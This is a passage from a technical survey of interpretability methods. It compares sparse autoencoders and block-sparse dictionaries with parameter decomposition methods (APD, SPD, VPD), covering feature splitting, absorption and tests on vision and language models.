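| Description length | Discourages combinations of nearly independent features | The shortest description is the most natural | None (digit images only) |
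| End-to-end SAE | Probably reduces splits that do not affect the output | Important features change the network's predictions | GPT-2 small |

The assumption that each latent has a single parent is doubtful. When Bussmann and colleagues linked the latents of ordinary SAEs of different sizes, some latents in the larger dictionaries matched several in the smaller ones. The researchers kept only the strongest link so that they could draw a tree. A latent for commas in computer code could reasonably belong under both "punctuation" and "code", but a tree has to leave out one of those relationships.

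It is also hard to judge whether a learned hierarchy is good. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* that the field has no agreed requirements and has relied mostly on selected examples. They drew requirements from taxonomy research and tested current SAEs trained on visual data against them. The latents generally offered a basis for sensible hierarchies, but the methods still had difficulty establishing good ones.

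Absorption scores cannot settle the question for language models either, because they cover only first letters. A harder test would use rare categories and concepts with several parents, and check whether ablating a general latent affects all the special cases beneath it. Curved features, such as dates or character counts, would need a different test because each value has neighbouring values rather than a parent category. A nested dictionary might represent these features with a few broad latents and many narrow ones, but its loss does not encode the order of the values.

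## Dictionaries whose units have several dimensions

Because an ordinary SAE spreads a circle over several latents, some researchers have built dictionaries whose units have more than one dimension. Most of these designs group directions into blocks, switch each block on or off as a whole, and let the coefficients within an active block vary freely.

### One block for a circle

A block-sparse dictionary has G blocks with b directions each. Write D_g for the matrix whose columns are the directions of block g, and z_g for its b coordinates, which give the amount of each direction to add. For an activation x, the ideal coordinates minimise

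½‖x − (D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + …)‖² + λ × (number of blocks with z_g ≠ 0)

The penalty counts active blocks and ignores the coordinates inside them, which can be negative.

Suppose activations lie on a circle of radius 1 and one block has two perpendicular directions in the circle's plane. The point at angle θ has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ) in this block, so the block alone reconstructs every point with zero error. Sixteen ordinary latents, with only one active at a time, left an error of 1.3%. A second block in the same plane would reduce neither the error nor the number of active blocks, so there is no incentive to keep splitting.

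A block can also preserve a general category. If one block contains the directions for "dog" and "labrador", it is active on every dog, and its coordinates show whether the dog is a labrador. This works only if the whole category fits in the block. Suppose there are twenty breeds with perpendicular directions, and each block has three dimensions. Ten blocks, each containing the dog direction and two breed directions, can reconstruct every dog with one active block. Adding a separate dog block would raise the number of active blocks to two, so the objective again favours splitting, this time into pairs of breeds.

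Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, derive the objective from a model of activations proposed in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, in which each activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds. They assume that each manifold fits in one block. Suppose that a block is active with probability π, that its coordinates are then equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of volume V, and that the activation includes noise of variance σ². The most probable coordinates minimise the loss above with

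λ = σ² log((1 − π)V / π)

The rarer a concept is, the more of the activation its block must explain to be worth activating.

Finding the best set of blocks exactly is too slow in general, so Fel and colleagues use one-step encoders. Their main version, the Grassmannian featurizer, has perpendicular directions within each block and uses the same directions to encode and decode. It keeps the k blocks with the largest ‖z_g‖, the length of block g's coordinate vector. A second version learns separate encoder and decoder directions, and a third penalises the sum of these lengths instead of fixing k.

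### Curves, light and shadow in vision models

Fel and colleagues first tested the three versions on artificial sums of known manifolds. The best-matching block explained 93–97% of the variance in each manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE.

They then studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons that detect curves at particular orientations. SAE latents trained on this model also cover narrow ranges of orientation, but one block with 16 dimensions was active at every orientation. As a curve turned through 360 degrees, a pattern that repeated once per turn accounted for 59% of the variance in the block's output. Patterns that repeated twice and three times per turn accounted for another 18% and 12%, respectively. The twice-per-turn pattern is the same for a curve and its upside-down copy, which would explain why some of the neurons respond to both. To check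 that the block had not created the twice- and three-times-per-turn patterns, the researchers gave it a signal with only the once-per-turn pattern and noise. The other two patterns then accounted for 0.04% each.

The largest set of experiments used DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. The researchers rendered twelve objects with the sun in different positions and looked for blocks that varied with the lighting. One block tracked the brightness of every object, and another tracked the amount of shadow. In the image generator SDXL, moving within a block for pretzels changed the kind of pretzel in the image.

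Larger blocks always improved reconstruction, so Fel and colleagues used description length to choose a block size. Blocks save bits because one label identifies several directions. With 4,096 blocks of three directions, identifying 16 active blocks takes about 148 bits, while identifying 48 active latents out of 12,288 takes about 449. However, every active block needs a coordinate for each of its directions. For the Grassmannian version, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. For the version with separate encoder and decoder directions, the best size was one to three, so single directions were sometimes as good as blocks.

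Fel and colleagues conclude that concepts in DINOv3 have about three dimensions on average, because blocks seemed to use only about three even when they had 16. But this number depends on their choice of measure, the stable rank, which stays low when one direction varies much more than the others. The effective rank, which gives more weight to the weaker directions, was about 10 for the same 16-dimensional blocks in two of the three versions.

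They did not test language models, and they suspect that blocks would suit language poorly because its structure unfolds over time.

### Blocks in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* nevertheless reports some benefits in language models. Its theoretical argument concerns a feature that varies in every direction within d dimensions. If only k latents can be active for that feature, and k is less than d, the number of latents needed to keep the error below ε grows at least as fast as

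(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

When k reaches d, only d latents are needed. This change can be abrupt. In an experiment on artificial data, each input contained four features, some of which had 16 dimensions. When the researchers reduced the L0 of a TopK SAE from 64 to 32, the average number of latents per 16-dimensional feature rose from 32 to 647, but the variance explained within those features fell from 93% to 47%. With blocks of eight directions and the same budget, about two blocks covered each feature and explained 83% of the variance within it.

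On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the paper compares a dictionary of 4,096 blocks, each with six directions, to SAEs that have the same total number of directions. Every dictionary has an L0 of 120, so the block dictionary has 20 active blocks per token.

| Measure | Blocks | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption | 11.3% | 21.7% | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| Absorption in word families | 23.9% | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.4% |
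| Model performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 86.3% | 87.7% | 88.4% |

The word families included weekdays, colours and countries. The word-family test compared whole blocks with single latents, which favours blocks, but the first-letter test scored individual directions in every dictionary.

The Matryoshka SAE had more absorption than ordinary SAEs, and first-letter absorption rose with L0. Both results conflict with earlier ones on Gemma-2-2B. Blocks did better on first letters only at some settings. At an L0 of 60, BatchTopK had slightly less absorption (9.1%, compared with 10.7% for blocks). On word families, blocks did best at all three L0 values.

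Another test measured whether the units that detect a family also show which member is present. A classifier using one block identified the member, such as the weekday a text mentioned, with an average accuracy of 86%, compared with 69% for the best SAE using up to six latents. However, the test allowed only SAE latents that were active on at least half of the family's examples. This rule excludes a latent active only for Tuesday, so the SAE might contain the same information in latents that the test left out.

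The researchers trained 4,096 blocks of eight directions each on Mistral-7B, the largest model they used. Eight blocks responded to month names, compared with 77 latents in a published SAE. Those eight blocks contain 64 directions, so grouping directions into blocks mainly reduces the number of units to inspect. In the dominant block, the months formed a ring in calendar order.

To test whether Mistral uses this block, the researchers gave it prompts that repeated a sentence but stopped just before the month. When they removed the block's directions from the activation at the first mention of the month, the probability that it would name a month next fell from 86% to 41%. Removing the weekday block's directions left that probability at 85%. Mistral therefore uses information in the month block, although the remaining 41% suggests that other directions also carry some of it.

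### Splitting, merging and the choice of block size

Blocks can still split a feature that would fit in one block. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* tests the Grassmannian version on 128 known features, half straight lines and half curved. The dictionary had 256 blocks of three directions, enough for two blocks per feature. The best block explained 77% of a feature's variance on average, compared with 36% for the best SAE latent. Grouping the SAE's latents after training, an approach that Engels and colleagues used to find circles, raised the SAE's average to 65%. When features were correlated, the grouped latents explained 59%, while the best block still explained 77%.

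Changing the number of blocks did not stop the splitting. Every feature had its own block in at least one of ten training runs, so a single block could capture any one of them. During training, two blocks often began to specialise in the same feature at about the same time, then moved apart until their directions were nearly perpendicular and each represented what the other missed.

The paper's remedy, Tournament Top-K, considers blocks in order of length and skips any block that overlaps too much with one already chosen. Each of the two overlapping blocks must then learn to represent the whole feature alone, which makes them more similar. Once they are similar enough, the block that has won more often keeps the feature permanently. The method raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90% on artificial data. In brief experiments with ordinary block dictionaries on DINOv3 and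 the image-and-text model CLIP, most features were still spread over several blocks. The study did not test language models.

The opposite error is to merge unrelated features. Three features with one direction each fit into a three-dimensional block. Merging them never increases the number of active blocks, and reduces it whenever two of them occur together. Some blocks in the study had merged up to three features this way. In GPT-2, one six-dimensional block was active on days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of the block. It might represent a general category of time words, or several features might share it.

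Blocks of different sizes should reduce merging, but they were hard to train. Larger blocks tended to have greater lengths, so they were selected too often. Dividing each length by √b overcorrected and favoured one-dimensional blocks. The researchers calculated that the right assignment of features to blocks would have a lower loss, but training never reached it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* instead uses large blocks and penalises dimensions they do not need. In a test with ten-dimensional blocks, the penalty reduced the average rank of blocks for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, so merging was still possible.

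Even a correct block can be hard to interpret. Rotating the directions inside a block and adjusting the coordinates to match does not change the output, so a single coordinate has no fixed meaning. Fel and colleagues use the length ‖z_g‖ to measure how strongly a concept is present, and principal component analysis to show how it varies. The analysis can reveal a circle, but its axes may mean nothing, because an evenly covered circle has the same variance in every direction. If a block has merged several features, each component may mix them.

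### The shapes that encoders assume

The choice of encoder also limits which concepts a dictionary can represent with a single unit. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) describes the usual SAE encoders as projections. The encoder computes a vector of scores, v = Ex + b, and replaces it with the nearest vector in an allowed set. For ReLU, the set contains every vector without negative entries. TopK also requires that at most k entries are nonzero. If v is (2, −1, 0.5), ReLU returns (2, 0, 0.5) and TopK with k = 1 returns (2, 0, 0). JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a second projection that switches each latent on or off.

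The activation function determines where in activation space each latent is active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent has a flat boundary, so it suits a concept that a hyperplane can separate from all others. TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and all need the same number of latents.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, for concepts that lie at different distances from one another. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, which is a point in activation space, and the strengths are

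f = sparsemax(−β‖x − w₁‖², −β‖x − w₂‖², …)

where β sets the scale. Sparsemax returns the nearest vector whose entries are nonnegative and add up to 1. If the squared distances multiplied by β are 0.1, 0.3 and 2.0, the strengths are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Only latents with nearby prototypes are active, and their number can vary from input to input.

On an artificial cluster that no flat boundary could separate from the others, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had F1 scores of at most 0.5, while SpaDE's best latent scored 1. In a second test, on artificial clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension.

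SpaDE also had the best single latents for ten image classes in the vision model DINOv2. The study's only language model was a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and SpaDE's best latents identified parts of speech perfectly in that model.

SpaDE does not prevent splitting. Different latents represented different parts of each cluster, and the researchers warn that latents can become too specialised. The experiments also covered only mutually exclusive concepts. Because the latents' strengths add up to 1, the decoder's output is a weighted average of its directions, plus an offset. Suppose that features a and b can occur alone or together. The point a + b lies outside the triangle with corners 0, a and b, so it is not a weighted average of those corners, and SpaDE would need another latent for the combination.

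Fel and colleagues found the same limitation in a mixture of factor analysers, a method that divides activations into regions with several dimensions each. The mixture explained only 38% of the variance on their artificial manifolds, but 88% when they added the regions' contributions instead of averaging them.

### Using the preceding text

The SAE training loss also treats every token separately, which assumes that the latents active on one token are independent of those active on the next. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on two pretrained language models. The activations at up to 500 preceding tokens explained as much as 80% of the variance in the current token's activation, although any 500 vectors would explain some of it by chance. Activations also occupied more dimensions later in a text.

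A fixed L0 may therefore become too small as a text continues. Lubana and colleagues prove that if L0 is no larger than a manifold's local dimension, an accurate SAE must use different sets of latents for some neighbouring points. A long context could thus cause splitting even if the same L0 was sufficient at the beginning.

Temporal Feature Analysis divides each activation into two perpendicular parts. An attention layer predicts the first part from earlier activations, and this part does not have to be sparse. The second part contains whatever is new at the current token, and a sparse dictionary describes it.

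In the language models, the predictable part separated the events in a story and followed smooth paths through user-assistant conversations. It also reflected the correct reading of sentences that initially mislead the reader. Existing SAEs did poorly on these tasks. The latents for the new part could still be described automatically, like those of an ordinary SAE.

This division might also reduce splitting among ordinary features. If the predictable part carries a document's topic, the sparse dictionary should be left with fewer features that commonly occur together. Absorption tests could then show whether its general latents are more reliable.

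## How parameter decomposition works and why it should not split

Dictionaries describe activations, which are the results of a network's computation, while parameter decomposition describes the weights that do the computing. It writes the weights as a sum of parts and tries to find parts such that only a few matter on any one input. Researchers can always add more latents to a dictionary, but the parts of a decomposition must add up to the same weights however many there are.

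### From activations to weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced parameter decomposition in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They repeat common criticisms of sparse dictionaries, including feature splitting and unexplained geometry, and add one about the connections between layers. SAE training makes latents sparse, but it does not encourage sparse connections between one layer's latents and the next layer's. Ten times as many latents in both layers can therefore mean a hundred times as many connections, even if the second layer only copies its input.

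Transcoders describe an MLP's computation by training a substitute to imitate it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object that the transcoder is wider than the MLP and has a different form, so it can compute things that the MLP cannot. Even a transcoder that imitates the MLP well does not show which weights to edit or how the network will behave on unfamiliar data.

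Braun and colleagues illustrate the alternative with the fact that the sky is blue. A network might store this fact across many neurons in several layers, but they expect it to correspond to a single direction in the space of all the network's weights. Changing the weights along that direction should alter the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, and removing that part of the weights should make no difference on other inputs.

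The parts therefore have four aims to meet:

- They add up to the network's weights.
- As few of them as possible matter on each input.
- The rest are removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
- Each part is simple.

Without the last aim, the whole network could count as one part, as Sharkey points out in the AXRP podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025).

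The requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination also matters. If two parts write opposite vectors, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone does, so both count as needed. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a decomposition that amounts to a lookup table. It has a separate part for every training input, built to give the right output on that input, plus one part that is never in use and makes the parts sum to the network's weights. If the test only removes all the unneeded parts together, this table passes perfectly but reveals nothing about the network.

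The stronger requirement also lets us combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second input, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

### Three methods

In the first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), each part had as many parameters as the whole network. For each input, APD used gradients to estimate every part's effect on the output, kept the k parts with the largest estimated effects, and trained the sum of those parts to reproduce the original network's output. Two other losses trained all the parts to add up to the original network's weights and kept each active part's matrices close to low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent input directions that affect its output.

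This used too much memory for anything but toy models, since storing a thousand parts takes a thousand times the network's memory. The researcher had to guess k, and only a narrow range of settings worked. The method also relied on gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change and can miss the effect of removing something. For example, when an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change barely affects it.

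Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) addressed all three problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD). SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, which take far less memory. It replaces the gradient estimates and the fixed k with a learned prediction of how much of each subcomponent can be removed on the current input. To test these predictions, it removes random amounts of the subcomponents it predicts are unneeded.

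Random removal mostly tests typical combinations of subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues searched decompositions trained this way for bad combinations and found some that ruined the output. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) therefore includes such a search in training. It also penalizes subcomponents that are needed too often.

| Method | Size of each part | How it picks the needed parts | How it tests the rest |
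|---|---|---|---|
| APD | As large as the network | Gradient estimates and a fixed k | Removes them all at once |
| SPD | One rank-one matrix | Learned prediction | Removes random amounts |
| VPD | One rank-one matrix | Learned prediction | Removes random amounts and searches for the worst combination |

### VPD step by step

For a weight matrix W, VPD proceeds as follows.

1. It writes the matrix as

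   W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Subcomponent c takes the dot product of the activation with v_c and outputs u_c scaled by the result. There can be more subcomponents than W has rows or columns. The remainder Δ is W minus the sum of the subcomponents, so the subcomponents and Δ always add up to W exactly.

2. A separate network predicts the causal importance g_c of every subcomponent at every token. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent must stay, and 0 means that any amount of it is removable. The method fixes the causal importance of Δ at 0.

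3. Each subcomponent gets a mask

   m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c

   where r_c lies between 0 and 1. If g_c is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r_c is. If g_c is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1.

4. The language model runs with each subcomponent multiplied by its mask, and Δ multiplied by a mask of its own. The method compares the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones.

Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses. The exponent γ starts at 2, which makes the problem easier at first, and falls to 0.4 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a simple count.

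| Loss | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | Change in the output when every r_c is random |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in the output when an optimiser picks the r_c to do the most damage |
| Importance | Sum of g_c^γ at each token |
| Frequency | Sum of g_c^γ × log₂(1 + the total of g_c^γ over the batch) |
| Remainder | Average squared entry of Δ |

The frequency loss is higher for one subcomponent that is needed on many tokens than for two that divide those tokens between them. A subcomponent with a causal importance of 1 on 1,000 tokens of a batch adds about 9,970 to the total before averaging, while two that are each needed on 500 of those tokens add about 8,970 together.

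In the main VPD experiment, the network that predicts causal importance has about 400 million parameters in its transformer layers alone, six times as many as the whole language model. If its predictions worked directly as switches, a network this large could do part of the computation itself by choosing which subcomponents to turn on. The masks prevent this because they let the predictor force a subcomponent to stay on but not to stay off.

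### Eight directions in a plane

The argument against splitting depends on that asymmetry. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates it with W as the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which copies its two-dimensional input. A sound decomposition has two subcomponents, one copying the horizontal part and the other the vertical part. Copying almost any input requires both.

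The job could also be split among eight subcomponents, each of the form uuᵀ, where u is one of eight unit vectors spaced 22.5 degrees apart. They need to cover only 180 degrees, because a subcomponent copies negative amounts as well as positive ones. If the input lies along one of the eight directions, the matching subcomponent alone copies it exactly. For inputs in between, the nearest subcomponent leaves an average squared error of 1.3%, the same as 16 latents left on a circle. Each input needs one subcomponent instead of two, so the importance loss is half as large. If unneeded subcomponents always stayed off, the split would be the better solution.

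But the other seven may be on. Turning on just one neighbour makes the output 1.89 times as long as it should be and rotates it by 11 degrees. With all eight on, the matrix is

u₁u₁ᵀ + … + u₈u₈ᵀ = 4I

where I is the identity matrix, and the output is four times too large. The seven are therefore not removable in any combination, even though removing all of them together does no harm.

Adding the remainder, Δ = I − 4I = −3I, makes the output correct when everything is on. But Δ has its own mask, which can vary independently of the masks on the other seven subcomponents. The table shows the output for an input u along one of the eight directions, with the matching subcomponent always on.

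| Other seven subcomponents | Remainder | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | u |
| On | On | u |
| On | Off | 4u |
| Off | On | −2u |

With random masks, the errors are as often positive as negative, but the average squared error equals the squared length of the input, the same as for a matrix that always outputs zero. An adversarial search can reach nine times that error. The remainder loss also penalises such a large Δ.

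Other repairs fail too. Ordinary subcomponents could fill the gap instead of Δ, but if their causal importance is 0, their masks vary as freely as Δ's, and if it is 1, they add to the importance loss. Dividing all eight subcomponents by four makes them add up to exactly I, but the matching subcomponent then supplies only a quarter of the output. An input along one of the eight directions therefore needs seven subcomponents, all but the one perpendicular to it, which is far more than the two needed in the sound decomposition.

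Requiring the parts to add up to the weights would not prevent splitting by itself. Braun and colleagues originally argued that adding finer parts would make the sum wrong, but an unused filler can always correct it. The independent masks rule out this filler.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) relax the treatment of Δ in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, which aims to decompose only what the network uses on a chosen set of inputs. On all other inputs, Δ stays fully on and carries every mechanism that the chosen inputs don't use. On the chosen inputs, Δ can still be removed adversarially, so it cannot compensate for a split there either.

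### More parts than dimensions

A decomposition may still have more subcomponents than the matrix has dimensions. In the earlier toy model, three features share two dimensions at angles of 120 degrees, and a ReLU removes the interference. The matrix that reads them out splits into three subcomponents, each reading one feature's direction and writing to that feature's output. When only the first feature is present, the other two subcomponents each write −½ to their outputs. The ReLU turns those values into zero, so the model's output is the same whether those two subcomponents are on, off or in between.

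These three subcomponents sum exactly to the matrix. Each input with a single feature needs only one of them, whereas it would need two from an ordinary rank-two decomposition. The method can therefore find features in superposition as long as the network suppresses the interference between them, but in the plane-copying example nothing downstream suppresses the extra copies.

### Where the argument stops

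Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that VPD does not suffer from splitting in principle or in practice. Their argument rules out unlimited splitting, but the losses can still favour absorption. Suppose a matrix applies two rules, writing o for all dogs and also q for labradors. As before, the activation is d for most dogs and d + l for labradors, where d and l are perpendicular unit vectors. Either pair below sums to this matrix.

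| | Dog rule and labrador rule | Other-dog rule and labrador rule |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents | odᵀ and qlᵀ | o(d − l)ᵀ and (o + q)lᵀ |
| Sum | odᵀ + qlᵀ | odᵀ + qlᵀ |
| Needed on other dogs | 1 | 1 |
| Needed on labradors | 2 | 1 |

In the right-hand pair, the other-dog rule gives exactly zero on labradors, because the dot product of d − l and d + l is zero. The labrador rule also gives zero on other dogs. Each rule can therefore be removed completely where the other is active, so the pair passes every ablation test, and its importance and frequency losses are lower.

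Even a single rule can be split into two subcomponents. A matrix that only writes o for every dog equals odᵀ, but it also equals o(d − l)ᵀ + olᵀ. Each dog needs one subcomponent either way, so the importance loss is equal. The frequency loss is lower for the pair, by about 9% if 300 of 1,000 dogs are labradors.

These examples depend on the two features keeping the same ratio of strengths. When the ratio varies, the other-dog rule no longer reads zero on labradors. The single general rule then has the lower loss in the second example, and in the first example the two pairs need the same number of subcomponents. The dog and labrador rules do better than the absorbed pair if "labrador" sometimes occurs without "dog".

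This kind of splitting is also limited. For each subcomponent to respond to one type of input and give zero on all the others, the activations must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the rest. A matrix with 768 inputs can therefore have at most 768 such subcomponents, unless a later nonlinearity removes some interference. An SAE's loss sets no comparable limit. Parameter decomposition should therefore stop the number of parts from growing with capacity, but a user still has to check whether a "dog" subcomponent is active on every breed.

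### What happens to feature geometry

Braun, Mendel and colleagues suggest that the latent for Albert Einstein points partly along the direction for physics because the network's physics-related mechanisms act only on activations that point partly that way. The angles between latents would then reflect which computations the concepts share. In Mendel's imaginary copy, where every feature gets a random direction, the weights that handle physics would no longer respond to Einstein.

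This explanation is a conjecture, and it competes with Prieto and colleagues' finding that co-occurrence in text can also produce clusters. A decomposition could help decide between them. If a subcomponent reads the shared direction and is needed both on inputs about Einstein and on other inputs about physics, the model uses the overlap in its computation.

The method handles curves and planes differently from a dictionary. The LessWrong post imagines a network that represents the time of day as an angle in a plane, with 24 hours to the full circle. To compute "three hours later", the network rotates the angle by 45 degrees. A transcoder would approximate this rotation R with many latents, each linking one time to another. The weights need only two subcomponents:

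R = (Re₁)e₁ᵀ + (Re₂)e₂ᵀ

where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions in the plane. Nearly every time of day needs both.

Neither subcomponent means much alone, since any other perpendicular pair in the plane would serve equally well. A researcher therefore has to form larger components by grouping subcomponents that the network needs on the same inputs. SPD left this step implicit. VPD searches for the grouping that gives the shortest description of the subcomponents' causal importances, but it only compares subcomponents at the same token. It can miss a mechanism in which an attention head matches a query at one token with a key at another, because the query and key subcomponents may never be needed at the same token.

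A decomposition also provides different information from a dictionary. In the clock example, it shows that the network adds three hours, but not what time it is. Braun and colleagues describe the parts as steps in an algorithm and propose defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. By this definition, "cat or car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism for that combination. If it has separate mechanisms for cats and cars, they are two features.

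### How much robustness to demand

Testing every combination of removals can reject a good decomposition. In theoretical models of superposition, inactive circuits each add a little noise to the output. Suppose 100 inactive circuits each add 0.01 to an output value and another 100 each subtract 0.01. With all of them on, the noise cancels. With random masks, the typical error is about 0.04. But an optimiser that keeps the first hundred and removes the second produces an error of 1, which could be as large as the signal. To pass, the decomposition would have to count all 200 circuits as needed, which would make its explanation of each input much longer.

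Bushnaq and colleagues agree that complete robustness is too strict. They want the optimiser to find faults that affect many inputs rather than exploit noise on a single one. During training, it therefore carries its choices over from one batch of text to the next and adjusts them only a few times per batch. During evaluation, it must use the same choices for every text in a batch.

They have no general answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest considering which removals a researcher would actually make. For instance, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents needed in biology texts and expect other texts to be unaffected. The set removed is unlikely to match the noise on any particular text about something else. They also concede that the inactive circuits play a small part in the computation, so a description that leaves them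 out is only mostly faithful.

A looser test could still rule out the eight-way split, which fails badly under random masks on every input. But a split whose parts interfere little with each other could be harder to distinguish from ordinary noise.

The test may also be too strict for mechanisms with several dimensions. If two subcomponents belong to one component, they need only be removable together. But VPD groups subcomponents only after training, so it requires each to be removable separately. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether this causes serious problems in practice.

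### Rank as a measure of simplicity

A rank-one matrix is a simple object, but it can still do two unrelated jobs. If two rules write the same vector u, their sum is

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

which also has rank one. When the two rules apply to different inputs, merging them leaves the importance loss unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a theoretical construction in which 64 circuits share layers only 21 neurons wide. Groups of eight circuits each collapse into a single rank-one matrix, so the rank limit and importance loss give no reason to separate them. They also saw signs of merging in trained decompositions, where some subcomponents seemed to do one thing when the activation pointed along v and something unrelated when it pointed the opposite way.

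They justify their remedy, the frequency loss, with an argument from description length. Errors in a frequently used subcomponent affect more inputs, so its numbers must be stored more precisely, which takes more bits. But the same loss can favour dividing a general rule into exclusive cases, as the dog example shows. A penalty strong enough to separate unrelated rules could therefore also separate related ones.

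Rank also depends on how the network arranges its layers. Braun and colleagues point out that spreading essentially the same computation over two layers instead of one can raise its total rank and make it look more complex. Bushnaq and colleagues want to minimise the length of a description of the computation, including its nonlinear steps. They call rank and frequency stand-ins for this length, which nobody yet has a general way to measure.

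### Whether a network has true parts

All three methods assume that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues say their parts are strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, if one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. The dog example gives a reason for doubt, because both pairs of rules add up to the same matrix, so the matrix alone cannot determine which pair is real. The choice depends on the inputs and on how the losses measure simplicity.

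A commenter on a forum post about VPD, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, suggests that the method relies on each part affecting only a small share of tokens. The respondent answers that VPD can find mechanisms in near-constant use. For example, it captures an attention layer's tendency to look at the previous token with one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. But the respondent accepts that many circuits in the same layer would be hard to separate if the network used all of them on every token. The earlier LessWrong post raises the same possibility of a core that no ablation can break up, such as the line detectors in an image model.

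Redundancy causes the opposite problem. If two modules do the same job and the output is correct when at least one is on, a decomposition can give one module a causal importance of 1 and the other 0. The decomposition passes every test because the first module always stays on, but the explanation omits the second. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that no version of the method has solved this problem, and that theirs may be more vulnerable to it because Δ can absorb the second module entirely.

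## Tests of parameter decomposition from toy models to Qwen-3-8B

Researchers can compare a decomposition with a network's true mechanisms only if they already know those mechanisms. The first tests therefore used toy models that theory could largely explain. For larger models, researchers rely on indirect tests, such as checking whether the number of parts in use stays the same when more are available.

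### Toy models with known mechanisms

Braun and colleagues introduced a set of toy models alongside APD, and Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same models with SPD. One model stores five features in two dimensions. Each column of its weight matrix corresponds to one feature, so the five columns should be the mechanisms. Of SPD's 20 subcomponents, five matched the columns with an average cosine similarity of 1.000, and the other 15 shrank almost to zero. SPD did equally well on a model with 40 features in ten dimensions. In both models, APD's components were only about 90% as long as the true columns.

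Two further models tested splitting directly. The researchers inserted an identity matrix between the two halves of each superposition model. A transcoder can keep splitting this kind of copying step. SPD used two subcomponents for the identity matrix in the two-dimensional model and ten in the ten-dimensional one, the fewest that can sum to each matrix. APD did not find the right mechanisms.

The next model has only 50 neurons but must compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs. SPD split the neurons' input weight matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each input. It treated the output weight matrix as one block of rank 50, most of which the network needs on every input. APD had split the output matrix into about 100 parts, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to a poor choice of k. But they had been unsure beforehand which answer was right, so even in a toy model the "known"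 mechanisms can be partly a matter of judgement.

SPD could also split the second matrix. When the researchers gave the importance loss too much weight, the rank-50 block broke up into roughly one subcomponent per input, causal importances fell well below 1, and reconstruction became much worse. The argument against splitting therefore holds only if the reconstruction losses are strong enough. The rise in error is easy to notice in a toy model, but it may be harder to recognise in a real language model, where every decomposition has some error.

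SPD also handled a network that spreads each computation over three layers, while APD had struggled with more than two.

### An induction circuit and two facts in GPT-2

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended SPD to transformers. The original method predicts a subcomponent's causal importance from the activation at one token. In a transformer, the same word can matter in one position and not in another, so they added a small attention layer that lets the predictor use other tokens.

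The toy transformer has two attention layers with one head each. It receives a sequence in which a marker token appears twice, and must output the token that followed the first marker. In the first layer, the position after the first marker attends to the marker and stores the fact that it follows one. In the second layer, the second marker's position attends to that position and copies its token. SPD could use up to 100 subcomponents per matrix. It used one for each query and key matrix, one for the first layer's value matrix, and 11 for the second layer's value matrix, which carries the copied token's identity.

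Christensen and Smith attribute the larger number in that last matrix to the need to distinguish 128 possible tokens. On average, the model needed only about five of the 11 at a time, so the decomposition divides the copying differently for different tokens. It is not known whether the network makes the same division. Christensen and Smith note that the true mechanisms are hard to establish even in a transformer this small.

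They then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. With so little data, the decomposition could easily add a new shortcut in weights that the two sentences do not use, such as a few subcomponents in the last layer that directly output "golf". To prevent this, they often replaced only a random selection of the layers, so that a shortcut in one layer could not rely on the rest of the decomposition.

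The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP, two were specific to the Bryant sentence (one for "obe" and one for "Bryant"), and one was specific to "Woods". Suppressing these three subcomponents' directions in the original weights made GPT-2 much less likely to name the right sport, with little effect on unrelated facts. GPT-2 could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected only the step from athlete to sport.

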